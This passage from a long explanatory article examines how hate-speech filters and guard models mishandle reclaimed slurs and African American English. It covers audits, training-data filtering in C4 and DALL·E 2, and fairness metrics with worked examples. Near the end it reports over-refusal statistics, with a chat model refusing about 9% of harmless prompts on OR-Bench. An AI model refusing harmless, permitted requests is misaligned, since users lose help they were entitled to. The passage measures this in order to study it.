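The main problem is the standard of comparison, the annotators' majority vote. On whether the n-word was reclaimed, the annotators agreed no better than chance (alpha = −0.03), so their majority vote is close to random and even an excellent judge would have a kappa near zero. With only 100 texts per slur, each kappa also has a margin of error of roughly ±0.2. The three sets of texts came from different mixtures of sources, with DynaHate supplying 65 of the b-word texts but only 44 of the n-word texts.

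The two labels can also apply to the same use. In 600 judgements about the n-word, annotators called 439 uses reclaimed and 276 derogatory, so at least 115 judgements must have applied both labels. This is partly because annotators were supposed to imagine a member as the author only when answering the question about reclamation. Chance and Chang acknowledge that members can also insult one another with a reclaimed word, but their two labels don't account for this.

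Perspective's minimum score of 0.40 for the n-word is better evidence of a problem because it doesn't depend on the disputed labels. The newer models' explanations are also better evidence. When they called the f-word reclaimed, they often mentioned LGBTQ people without prompting, but for the n-word they referred vaguely to "communities" and named Black people only after the prompt mentioned use within the group.

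### What happened when the prompt included definitions

A guard model with a written policy might do better if the policy explained reclamation. Chance and Chang tested this by adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt, a method they call steering. They didn't steer Llama Guard 3 or WildGuard, whose outputs don't vary with such a prompt.

Steering improved the labels from GPT-4o, Gemma 2, OpenAI's service and ShieldGemma, but for Llama 3.1 and WildLlama, more of the changed answers were wrong than right. The models also classified how each slur was used, choosing from eight categories such as quotation, sarcasm and counter-speech. Gemma 2's accuracy on this task rose from 25% to 41%, while WildLlama's fell from 28% to 5% because it began to use only three categories.

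Besides changing the definitions, the new prompt told the models to act as experts in sociolinguistics and to assume that the author belonged to the group. The annotators had made the same assumption when they judged reclamation, but the original prompt didn't include it. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from asking the models the same question as the annotators. A version that added only this assumption would have separated its effect from that of the other changes.

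The explanations suggest that the definitions had little influence on which label the models chose. Words from the new prompt, such as "camaraderie" and "low opinion", became common in the models' explanations. "Reclamatory", which appeared only in the new prompt, became the most characteristic word in explanations of why a use of the n-word was *derogatory*. The models had often cited details such as emojis under the earlier prompt, but with the new one they mostly restated the definitions, whichever label they chose.

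### Why ShieldGemma seemed to improve

Chance and Chang steered ShieldGemma differently, by adding a statement to its hate speech policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. Its F1 score then rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain in the audit. F1 combines precision, the share of texts labelled "reclaimed" that really are, with recall, the share of reclaimed texts that the system finds:

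F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

ShieldGemma seems to have become more lenient without becoming much better at telling the two uses apart. The table shows the average change in its estimated probability that a text broke the policy.

| | Reclaimed uses | Derogatory uses |
|---|---|---|
| All three slurs | −0.13 | −0.06 |
| N-word | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| B-word | −0.02 | −0.05 |

Scores for derogatory uses of the n-word fell almost as much as scores for reclaimed uses, and for the b-word the derogatory scores fell more. Overall, the drop looks more specific to reclaimed uses, but this may be partly because the n-word, whose scores fell a lot for both uses, probably makes up a larger share of the reclaimed texts than of the derogatory ones.

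A general drop in scores raises F1 here because most of the texts were reclaimed and ShieldGemma had been flagging too many of them. A filter that never blocks anything in effect labels every text "reclaimed", which gives a precision of 0.59, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.74. ShieldGemma's improved F1 is still lower than that. The drop will also put some derogatory texts below the threshold, and F1 mostly does not reflect those errors.

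Chance and Chang tested only one set of definitions, mostly on models from 2024, and three of the four general-purpose models are small. Newer models may handle definitions much better, and examples written by community members may work better than definitions. The audit shows that adding a sentence about reclamation to a policy can raise a filter's score without making it better at distinguishing reclaimed from derogatory uses, so a developer should also check how the filter handles derogatory texts.

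### Guessing who the author is

If the speaker matters, a filter could try to find out who is speaking. Researchers explored this in MultiPRIDE, a 2026 competition in which 19 teams built systems to recognise reclaimed LGBTQ slurs in English, Italian and Spanish tweets. One track let teams use only the tweet, while the other also let them use information about its author, such as their profile biography.

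In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) tried to infer whether people tweeting in Italian and Spanish had some LGBTQ affiliation. They had a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, guess this from each tweet and the user's biography. They then trained one network to reproduce the guesses and combined it with another that looked for reclaimed slurs. A learned gate set how much weight each network got for each tweet.

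The extra network didn't help. Its average F1 across the two labels was 0.88 for Italian and 0.64 for Spanish, compared with 0.90 and 0.67 for a simpler system. Neither difference was statistically significant. The simpler system also had access to the biographies, so they may still be useful even though an explicit guess about identity added nothing measurable.

Even guessing every author's identity correctly would leave much of the problem unsolved. DeepSeek classed 430 Italian tweets as written by affiliated authors, but only 207 Italian tweets contained a reclaimed use, so at most 48% of the affiliated authors' tweets did. For Spanish, it was at most 37%. Biographies can also be uninformative. One author cheerfully tweeted in Spanish about waking up more of a [slur] than usual, but their biography gave only a profession, architect, and a city in Colombia.

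Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara (2026), in *Challenger at MultiPRIDE*, used the same method to detect reclaimed slurs in Italian, English and Spanish, but the results varied widely by language. Their system found 76% of the reclaimed uses in Italian but only 32% in English. If a website used it to exempt reclaimed slurs from blocking, about two thirds of the English ones would stay blocked. The Spanish system found 88% of reclaimed uses, but 63% of the tweets it labelled as reclaimed did not contain reclaimed uses.

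Filters that infer sexual orientation raise a serious privacy objection even if they work, because they create a record that a government or an employer might obtain. GLAAD, an American LGBTQ advocacy group, has warned about this repeatedly. In Axios' *GLAAD's CEO says AI bias puts LGBTQ+ people at risk* (2026), its chief executive, Sarah Kate Ellis, said that AI models can detect who people are from the questions they ask, and that being LGBTQ is still illegal in 60 countries. Chance and colleagues oppose predicting authors' identities because it supports surveillance. Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge the risks to privacy and consent, and say they used the guesses only to train their system, not to identify individuals.

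Impersonation is a more practical objection. If a rainbow flag in a profile exempted a user from the slur filter, harassers would add one. Users have no reasonable way to prove that they are gay, and requiring proof would deny the exemption to people who haven't come out. Wrong guesses about who is gay would also be insulting, because blocking a gay man's post would imply that he didn't sound gay enough to use the word.

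### Should the rule depend on the speaker?

The argument for a rule that depends on the speaker is that people already judge slurs this way. The annotators were about twice as likely to want the n-word or the f-word reported when they imagined the author as an outsider. A filter that doesn't account for this difference treats a greeting the same way as an attack, and many of the people it blocks belong to the group it was meant to protect.

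In *Build for Everyone* (2026), a set of recommendations for AI companies, the advocacy group GLAAD criticizes filters that can't distinguish hate speech from reclaimed language, humor or satire. GLAAD asks companies to catch new slurs and harassment without suppressing legitimate LGBTQ expression. Axios' *GLAAD warns AI could deepen anti-LGBTQ bias* (2026) adds that the problems GLAAD describes extend to other minorities and to politically disfavored groups.

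The conservative Daily Caller News Foundation's *Gay Group Has A Problem With Your AI* accused GLAAD of a double standard for wanting companies to censor homophobic speech but leave gay expression alone. The conservative site WND republished the article on 18 June 2026, crediting Benedict Segrest, under the more pointed headline *Promoters of homosexuality insist AI censor 'homophobia' but allow 'gay' expression*.

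The article quotes Ellis as saying "Neutrality is no longer an option". In GLAAD's document, the next sentence is a call for companies to take deliberate steps to make their products safe, so Ellis may have meant that they shouldn't be passive. But the suspicion of one-sidedness has some basis, since GLAAD also objects to chatbots that present conversion therapy as one side of a debate. GLAAD answers that major medical organisations have condemned the practice. The article also fairly points out that one of the studies GLAAD cites relied on anonymous Reddit posts that left out the users' prompts.

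The article's objection also applies to reclaimed slurs, though the article doesn't discuss them. If a site lets a gay man post a sentence but removes the same sentence when a straight man posts it, the straight man can reasonably say that the site judged him rather than his words. Many people think speech rules should be the same for everyone, and someone can think so without being hostile to gay people.

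GLAAD asks for filters that recognise reclaimed language, but not for a rule that depends on who is speaking. It also asks engineers to ensure that AI systems never guess a user's identity traits. For insular reclamation, it is hard to meet both demands. GLAAD would allow companies to use identity information that people actively chose to provide, which protects privacy better but makes impersonation easier. It also wants trained people to make the final decision in potentially harmful cases. They could look at the conversation around a post, but the annotators' disagreements suggest that the outcome would often depend on which moderator got the case.

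A site could also apply one rule to everyone, based on how the slur is used. People could quote a slur, discuss it or apply it to themselves, but not use it to attack someone. "I'm a big black [b-word] and I love it!", one of the texts in the corpus, would pass no matter who wrote it. For the f-word and the n-word, the annotators agreed more about whether a use was derogatory than about whether it was reclaimed, so moderators might find this rule easier to apply consistently.

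Such a rule would satisfy much of the conservative objection and still unblock a lot of harmless speech. But it would also allow outsiders to use the n-word as a friendly greeting, which many Black users would not find friendly. A site could leave those cases to the recipients, who usually know who is talking to them and can report messages they find abusive.

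## Filters applied to training data

Unlike a filter on prompts or answers, a filter on training data usually removes a whole document, including the parts nobody would object to, and users don't see its mistakes. Losing one page has little effect on a model trained on hundreds of millions. But if a filter removes pages in one dialect more often, the model learns less of that dialect, which affects everyone who uses the model.

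Developers have a reason to filter aggressively at this stage. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, a 2022 post about an image generator, explains that it is much harder to make a model forget something than to teach it something new later. OpenAI therefore set its filters to catch nearly all violent and sexual images, accepting many false positives. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images broke no rule.

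### The C4 word list

The best-documented case is C4, the "Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus", which Google researchers made from an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) lists the cleaning rules. The researchers removed pages with fewer than five sentences, pages with a curly bracket (a sign of computer code), and pages of any length that contained even one word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words".

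The stock-image company Shutterstock originally wrote that list to keep embarrassing words out of its search suggestions and recommendations. Its *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* gives the test for including a word: "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" The company admits the choice is subjective and invites anyone to add words. This approach is sensible for search suggestions, since users can still type "sex" if the search box doesn't suggest it, but in C4 the same entry deletes a page about sex education.

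*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the list. The list removed 30 million of 395 million pages (7.6%) but 21% of the words, so removed pages averaged about 1,400 words, compared with about 430 for the pages that stayed. Long pages are more likely to be removed because one match is enough. If one word in 10,000 is on the list, a 500-word page has about a 5% chance of being removed, and a 5,000-word page has a 39% chance.

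Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Sixteen groups, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Some of the other groups contained hate speech, but others were about medicine, law, religion and infant care.

They then searched for 22 kinds of identity mention and measured how closely each was tied to removal:

PMI = log [P(mention and removal) ÷ (P(mention) × P(removal))]

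Pointwise mutual information is zero when mentioning an identity is unrelated to a page's removal, and positive when pages that mention it are removed more often than average. It was highest for the sexual orientations "lesbian", "gay", "bisexual", "homosexual" and "heterosexual". Since "heterosexual" is among them, the list seems to have removed discussion of sexuality in general. This still affects gay people more, because writers rarely mention that a couple is straight.

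A high PMI doesn't prove that the removals were mistakes, since a lot of pornography uses the word "lesbian". Dodge and colleagues therefore read a random sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They classed 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages as non-offensive or non-sexual, and several of the removed pages were about same-sex marriage or dating. The percentages are rough because the sample was small, but they suggest that a substantial minority of the removals were errors.

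The differences between dialects were larger. Dodge and colleagues assigned each page to its most likely dialect, using Blodgett and colleagues' estimator.

| Most likely dialect | Share of pages the list removed | Share of the finished C4 |
|---|---|---|
| AAE | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | About 2% |

One likely reason is that the list includes the spelling of the n-word that Black speakers often use among themselves. The filtering also affected T5, the language model that Raffel and colleagues trained on C4. They built its vocabulary from the filtered text, so T5 has no unit for the word "sex" and processes it as "s" followed by "ex". Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word lists to filter web text.

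### How much AAE is left

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) used the same estimator on 12 open training datasets. The highest share of AAE documents was 0.18%, in RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered collection. The share was 0.12% in Dolma, 0.03% in FineWeb and 0.007% in the first RedPajama. In FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational text, it was 0.0009%, or about one document in 110,000.

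By their counts, AAE made up 0.11% of documents without the C4 word list and 0.07% with it. The list removed a large part of the AAE, but AAE was already so scarce that dropping the list would not have given T5 much of it to learn from. Much of that scarcity presumably comes from which pages people write and which ones Common Crawl collects.

Even these small shares are too high. Three native speakers of AAE judged 1,054 of the C4 texts. They found features of the dialect in only 45% of the texts to which the estimator gave a probability between 50% and 60%, and in 23% of those above 90%. Many of the misclassified texts were lists of search terms or names of artists such as Lil Wayne. The estimator was trained on tweets, and on web pages it apparently gives its highest probabilities to text that isn't dialect at all.

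That error could undermine the 42% removal rate, because some of the removed "AAE" pages may have been spam. But the annotators found real AAE more often among the removed texts than among the ones that stayed. A separate program also detected each of 17 grammatical features, such as habitual "be", less often after filtering. The list therefore seems to have removed a disproportionate amount of AAE, though the exact rate is uncertain.

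The quality of the remaining text is another problem. About 12% of the supposed AAE documents in C4 shared a run of at least eight tokens (words or parts of words) with hip hop lyrics. Annotators thought that 51% of the texts that did contain AAE features were probably not written by a native speaker, and most of those didn't seem to be written by a human. Some came from companies imitating the dialect in advertisements, as in "Ball out by clicking the link below."

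The annotators also judged that 24.5% of the texts reinforced stereotypes and that 28.9% were inappropriate for a chatbot to produce. Both figures are weak evidence, because the annotators agreed with each other no better than chance about stereotypes and only slightly about appropriateness.

Adding more African American English to the training data isn't necessarily an improvement. Deas and colleagues warn that collecting it without the community's consent may threaten people's privacy, and they cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answer in standard English. A chatbot can understand a dialect without imitating it, but it probably has to be trained on decent examples of that dialect.

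### What newer datasets filter out

The field has partly moved away from C4's word list. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes a 15-trillion-token dataset filtered with a blocklist of adult websites, a test for English and several rules about text quality. The paper also reports testing C4's cleaning rules individually, but the word list isn't among them. Dolma, by contrast, uses both rules and a classifier to remove toxic text. However, developers have included C4 itself in the training data of later models, including the first Llama.

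Developers of commercial models publish much less about their filtering. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports and found eight kinds of filtering strategy, including toxicity classifiers, word lists and website blocklists. Reports on ten models or model families, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, did not mention filtering harmful text. Others described it in a sentence or two. OpenAI's 2026 summary for GPT-6 Astra is similarly general, so outsiders can't check which groups' text the filters remove.

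Stranisci and Hardmeier also ran seven filters on samples from Common Crawl and counted how many mentions of well-known people each removed. They looked up the people's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database. "Postcolonial" in the table covers people from formerly colonized countries and minorities such as African Americans. These are the results for six of the filters:

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Postcolonial men | Postcolonial women |
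|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock's list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Terms from Hatebase | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages shared on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

Shutterstock's list and Dolma's classifier removed women much more often than men. Some of this was intended, since the most common occupation among the removed Western women was pornographic actor, but some of it made no sense. One of the five most frequent matches for the Hatebase terms, for example, was "married to". The percentages for the list also understate how much C4 removed, because Stranisci and Hardmeier removed single sentences where C4 dropped whole pages.

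The quality filters in the last two rows may matter more than the toxicity filters because they remove far more text. They compare each document with a collection that developers consider good. They don't make the data safer, though. The Reddit-based filter kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those that other filters had flagged as harmful.

Deas and colleagues tested 16 training-data filters on African American English (AAE), including language detectors, toxicity classifiers, quality classifiers and language models that rate documents. Thirteen gave lower scores to AAE texts from RedPajama-v2 than to white-aligned texts. But the AAE texts were those that the estimator rated at 80% or higher, and in C4, annotators found the least real AAE in that range. If many of the texts were lists of search terms, a quality filter was right to give them lower scores.

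In a second test, which used AAE from known sources, most of the filters scored transcripts of real conversations higher than tweets or lyrics. The test included no white-aligned conversations for comparison, so it can't show whether the filters treat the two dialects equally.

Language detectors can also discard English that they fail to recognize. C4 kept only pages that its detector rated at least 99% likely to be English, while FineWeb's threshold was 65%. *AboutMe* (Lucy et al., 2024) found that common detectors overlook English from countries where it isn't the main language, especially in Asia, even among pages of similar length and topic.

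### What filtering does to a text model

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested whether removing text from the training data makes a model worse. They trained one language model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, and three more on versions of C4 without the pages that scored above a threshold on Perspective API. Thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 left 85%, 57% and 22% of the pages.

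To measure how well a model knows a kind of text, researchers check how much probability it gives to each next token:

loss = average of −log(probability of the actual next token)

perplexity = e^loss

Before the extra filtering, the model's loss was already higher on tweets in African American English (AAE) than on white-aligned tweets, at 5.53 and 4.77. These losses correspond to perplexities of about 252 and 118. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Filtering raised the loss on both groups of tweets, but more on AAE. It also raised the loss more for text about actresses than for text about actors, although the unfiltered model had handled the two equally well. Among ethnic groups, the loss rose most for text about Hispanic Americans.

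The filtering reduced toxicity as measured by Perspective. Given harmless prompts, the original model produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries for 44% of prompts, and the most strictly filtered model did so for 17%. However, 30% of the filtered model's texts that Perspective rated toxic mentioned the word "gay". Human raters found similar levels of toxicity in a sample of continuations of AAE and white-aligned tweets, but Perspective rated the continuations of AAE tweets toxic more often. A developer who uses the same classifier to filter the data and to check the result may keep tightening the filter to remove toxicity that isn't there.

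Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found similar damage with other methods. They made an existing model, GPT-2, less toxic in four ways. One trained it further on non-toxic comments, and the other three steered or selected its output as it wrote. One of the steering methods raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless white-aligned tweets and 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities.

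With another method, GeDi, the model's perplexity on AAE rose from about three times its perplexity on white-aligned English to almost 400 times at the strongest setting. That is an extreme case, and the human ratings are more useful. Crowdworkers compared the detoxified models' continuations of 50 tweets in each dialect with the original GPT-2's, and the detoxified models did worse on AAE in topic, fluency and style. One GeDi continuation of an AAE tweet read "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

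Xu and colleagues blame toxicity datasets in which African American English and identity terms often appear in texts labeled toxic. Their experiment shows what a biased classifier can do to a model, but it doesn't test filtering before training, because GPT-2 had already learned from unfiltered text. Welbl and colleagues provide more relevant evidence on that question, though their model was fairly small and their strictest filter discarded far more data than most developers would accept.

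### Missing women in DALL·E 2

OpenAI found the same kind of side effect in images. To check its filters for DALL·E 2, it trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. Given the prompt "a ceo", the version trained on the full data produced more images of men than women, and the one trained on the filtered data produced almost only men.

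OpenAI then counted words in the captions and found that the filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and "man" by 6%. It suggested that the original data may have shown women in sexualized contexts more often, and that the classifiers themselves may have been biased. This difference alone doesn't explain the CEO pictures. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, the share of "woman" would have fallen only from 50% to 48%. Either the filters removed more women from certain kinds of picture, or training amplified a small difference.

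To correct the imbalance, OpenAI gave more weight to the kinds of image that the filters had thinned out. It trained a simple classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and then weighted each surviving image by

weight = P(unfiltered | image) ÷ P(filtered | image)

An image with an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered data gets a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4, so it counts four times in training. OpenAI kept the classifier that estimates this probability weak so that it would learn broad categories rather than copy the filters' decisions. After reweighting, the changes in the frequency of "man" and "woman" shrank to about 1%, and the model's pictures became much more like those of the unfiltered version.

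Reweighting can only increase the influence of examples that remain after filtering. It worked for women because the filtered dataset still contained a very large number of pictures of them. The same method applied to African American English in C4 would give extra weight to song lyrics and advertisements. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, OpenAI changed the filters themselves for that version. It loosened the broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones, partly to reduce the bias against generating women.

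### Is there a feedback loop?

These findings suggest a possible feedback loop in which filters remove AAE from the training data, the resulting model misreads AAE, and developers use that model to build a filter that removes even more AAE. Researchers have shown some of these steps but not the whole loop.

Good evidence shows that some filters remove AAE disproportionately, especially the C4 word list. Welbl and colleagues also showed that the model they tested got worse at predicting AAE when trained on more strictly filtered text. Developers also build filters using language models. Examples include guard models and FineWeb-Edu's filter, which learned from ratings that Llama 3 gave to web pages.

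The least supported claim is that a safety filter built on a model trained on filtered data treats African American English (AAE) less fairly. Welbl and colleagues come closest to testing it. They built one toxicity classifier on their original model, which had an F1 score of 0.78, and another on the most strictly filtered model, which scored 0.73. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite a 2024 study by Longpre and others that also found that removing toxic text makes a model worse at recognizing toxicity. Neither result is broken down by dialect, so the weaker classifier may have flagged more harmless AAE or just missed more abuse in every dialect.

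Even if every step in this feedback loop occurs, the loss of African American English (AAE) won't necessarily grow with each model, because developers usually start each new dataset from the web. If every filter removes 40% of the AAE, each new model gets 60% of the AAE on the web, not 60% of what the previous model got. The problem grows only if each filter is worse than the one before, and larger models and better labeled examples could make later filters more accurate. Machine-written text is a more direct danger, because a model can fill the web with poor imitations of AAE that the next model may then learn from.

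A fairly inexpensive experiment could test whether filtering a language model's training data affects how often a toxicity classifier built from that model flags harmless African American English. Researchers would train two small language models that differ only in whether a filter had screened their data, turn both into classifiers with the same labeled examples, and compare the two rates.

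## How unequal blocking is measured

An experiment like that would produce two false positive rates. Researchers compare such rates in several ways, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same filter. In an invented example, a filter gives every text one of four scores, and a tester runs it on 1,000 harmless texts about gay people, 1,000 harmless texts about deaf people, and 100 attacks on each group.

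| Texts | Score 0.1 | Score 0.4 | Score 0.6 | Score 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, about gay people | 800 | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| Harmless, about deaf people | 700 | 100 | 160 | 40 |
| Attacks on gay people | 5 | 10 | 15 | 70 |
| Attacks on deaf people | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |

A threshold of 0.7 blocks only the texts that score 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 also blocks those that score 0.6.

| | Gay people, threshold 0.7 | Deaf people, threshold 0.7 | Gay people, threshold 0.5 | Deaf people, threshold 0.5 |
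|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless texts blocked | 8% | 4% | 12% | 20% |
| Attacks let through | 30% | 60% | 15% | 30% |

### Differences and ratios

At a threshold of 0.7, the false positive rates are 8% and 4%. The difference is 4 percentage points, or 40 extra blocks in every 1,000 harmless texts, and the ratio is 2.

Proebsting and colleagues also use a ratio, but they compare each group with the whole test set:

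speech suppression for group *i* = (false positive rate for group *i*) ÷ (false positive rate for all texts)

The overall rate here is 120 ÷ 2,000, or 6%, so the ratio is 1.33 for gay people and 0.67 for deaf people. Proebsting and colleagues prefer a ratio because it shows disparities even when all the rates are low and can be used to compare services that differ in overall strictness.

A ratio can look alarming when the difference is tiny. If a filter wrongly blocks 5 in 10,000 texts about one group and 1 in 10,000 about another, the ratio is 5 but the difference is 0.04 percentage points. A filter that wrongly blocks 40% and 30% has a ratio of only 1.33, though it blocks far more texts about both groups. On film plots and other texts related to generative AI, OpenAI's moderation service had a higher ratio for texts about men than Anthropic's Claude (5.05 versus 2.96), but it wrongly blocked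 a smaller share of those texts (about 15% versus about 25%). The difference can also make a problem look too small. If a company checks 100 million harmless texts about a group each day, a difference of 0.04 percentage points means 40,000 extra blocks a day.

Another drawback of comparing a group's rate with the overall rate is that the overall rate includes the group itself. With two groups of equal size, the ratio can't exceed 2, even if the filter blocks only one group's texts.

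For services that return scores rather than verdicts, Proebsting and colleagues divide the median score of the group's harmless texts by the median for all harmless texts. This ratio can miss unequal blocking because texts are blocked for high scores, which have little effect on a median. In the example, both medians are 0.1, so the ratio is 1 and the filter looks perfectly fair.

An older measure, the false positive equality difference, adds up the gaps between each group's false positive rate and the overall rate. Here it comes to 2 + 2 = 4 points. The sum grows with the number of groups and doesn't show which group has the highest rate. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey, lists it among the standard measures.

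All the measures based on verdicts depend on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, the filter wrongly blocks twice as many texts about gay people as about deaf people. At 0.5, it wrongly blocks 12% of harmless texts about gay people and 20% of those about deaf people, because many harmless texts about deaf people score 0.6. An auditor who tests only one threshold can therefore misidentify which group is worse off for customers who use another.

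### Errors in both directions

The equalized-odds condition requires a filter to block the same share of harmless texts about each group *and* the same share of harmful ones:

P[Ŷ = 1 | Y = *y*, I = *a*] = P[Ŷ = 1 | Y = *y*, I = *b*], for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1

At 0.7, the example does not meet either criterion. The filter blocks more harmless texts about gay people than about deaf people, but it also catches 70% of the attacks on gay people, compared with 40% of the attacks on deaf people. A measure that covers only false positives, like the speech suppression ratio, doesn't capture the gap in attacks caught.

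A filter can satisfy equalized odds and still wrongly block half of every group's harmless texts. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) describe another problem in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*. If two identity terms never appear in the same kinds of sentence, a filter might classify every existing sentence correctly, and so satisfy equalized odds, but still make mistakes if someone swapped the terms.

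Flag rates for unlabelled texts, such as those Davidson and colleagues compared for AAE, can suggest bias where none exists. Suppose a filter blocks 5% of harmless texts and 80% of harmful ones, whichever group they concern. If 30% of the texts about one group and 10% of those about another are harmful, the filter will block 27.5% of all texts about the first group and 12.5% of all texts about the second.

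Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, correct for this in an audit of chatbot refusals. They recalculate each group's rate as if every group had the same share of harmful texts:

adjusted rate = (rate for the group's harmless texts × overall share of harmless texts) + (rate for its harmful texts × overall share of harmful texts)

If 20% of all texts are harmful, both groups get an adjusted rate of 20%. But 13% of the blocked texts about the first group are harmless, compared with 36% for the second. When one group attracts more abuse, a filter that makes mistakes generally can't equalize both its error rates and the share of its blocks that are wrong across groups.

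### Measures that don't depend on a threshold

Researchers can avoid choosing a threshold by checking whether the filter scores harmful texts higher than harmless ones. The usual measure is AUC, the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. It equals the probability that a random harmful text scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

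Borkan and colleagues calculate three versions for each group, and call all other texts the "background":

- Subgroup AUC compares harmless and harmful texts about the group itself.
- BPSN AUC ("background positive, subgroup negative") compares harmless texts about the group with harmful texts from the background. A low value warns of over-blocking.
- BNSP AUC ("background negative, subgroup positive") compares harmful texts about the group with harmless texts from the background. A low value warns of missed abuse.

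The BPSN AUC for gay people works as follows. A harmless text that scores 0.1 is below 90% of the attacks on deaf people and ties with the other 10%, which gives 0.95. The corresponding values for scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 are 0.80, 0.55 and 0.20. Weighting these by how many harmless texts about gay people get each score gives

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.80 + 0.04 × 0.55 + 0.08 × 0.20 = 0.86

| | Gay people | Deaf people |
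|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| BPSN AUC | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| BNSP AUC | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Average equality gap, harmless texts | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average equality gap, harmful texts | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| Pinned AUC | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Perspective's first version shows why one AUC isn't enough. On simple test sentences with the word "homosexual", its subgroup AUC was 0.98, so it separated harmless sentences from toxic ones almost perfectly. But its BPSN AUC, which compares harmless sentences with the word to toxic sentences without it, was 0.43. The harmless sentences usually scored higher, so no single threshold could have worked both for sentences with the word and for those without it.

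A group's BPSN AUC can be low because the filter gives low scores to attacks on other groups, not only because it gives high scores to harmless texts about the group. In the invented example, the value for gay people is low partly because the attacks on deaf people score low. If the filter scored those attacks like the attacks on gay people, the value would rise from 0.86 to 0.91 without any change in the scores of harmless texts about gay people.

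The average equality gap is ½ minus the probability that a background text scores higher than one of the group's texts, when both are harmless or both are harmful. Zero is ideal, and a positive value means the group's texts tend to score higher. The measure can detect a shift in scores too small to rank harmless texts above harmful ones. But for harmless texts about gay people the gap is −0.05, so they score slightly lower overall, even though a threshold of 0.7 blocks twice as many of them. Borkan and colleagues also show that none of their measures changes when a group's scores are merely more spread out, as long as the scores of harmful and harmless texts don't overlap.

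These measures replaced pinned AUC, which mixes equal numbers of texts from the group and from the whole test set and calculates one AUC for the mixture. In *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) showed that a model's pinned AUC can change when only the test set changes. They took a test set with 1,514 sentences containing "gay", half of them toxic, and randomly deleted half of the harmless ones. This raised the pinned AUC of Perspective's first version for "gay" from 0.87 to 0.91. The score changed because pinned AUC is a weighted average of four separate AUCs, and the weights depend on how many harmful and harmless texts each group has, which varies a lot between real groups.

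### How many texts a test needs

A gap between two groups may be luck. The usual 95% confidence interval for a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, measured on n₁ and n₂ texts, is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

If a filter blocks 8% of harmless texts about gay people and 4% of those about a comparison group, with 1,000 texts per group, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is 4 ± 2.1 percentage points, so the gap is probably real. With 100 texts per group, the interval is 4 ± 6.6 points, so the filter might treat both groups equally or even favor gay people. A tester needs about 550 harmless texts per group to have an 80% chance of getting an interval that excludes zero when the true rates are 8% and 4%, and about 6,700 when they are 5% and 4%.

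Published tests vary widely in precision. Al Hasan and Biswas report that the chat model Falcon3-7B refused 9.47% ± 0.20 of the roughly 80,000 harmless prompts in OR-Bench and 8.89% ± 3.53 of the 250 in XSTest. The XSTest figure is probably also too low. All the rates reported for that test are multiples of 1/450, which suggests that Al Hasan and Biswas divided by all 450 prompts, including the 200 harmful ones. If so, 8.89% represents 40 refusals, which is 16% of the 250 harmless prompts.

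The formula also fails when a filter makes no errors in the test, because it gives a margin of error of zero. If a filter makes no errors in 200 texts, its true error rate could still be up to about 1.5%.

If a tester inserts 50 identity terms into 20 template sentences, the resulting 1,000 texts have only 20 different contexts, and the formula will overstate the precision. Proebsting and colleagues used the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples from the test set and recalculates the result each time. With templates, the tester should draw whole templates rather than individual texts.

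### Swapping one word

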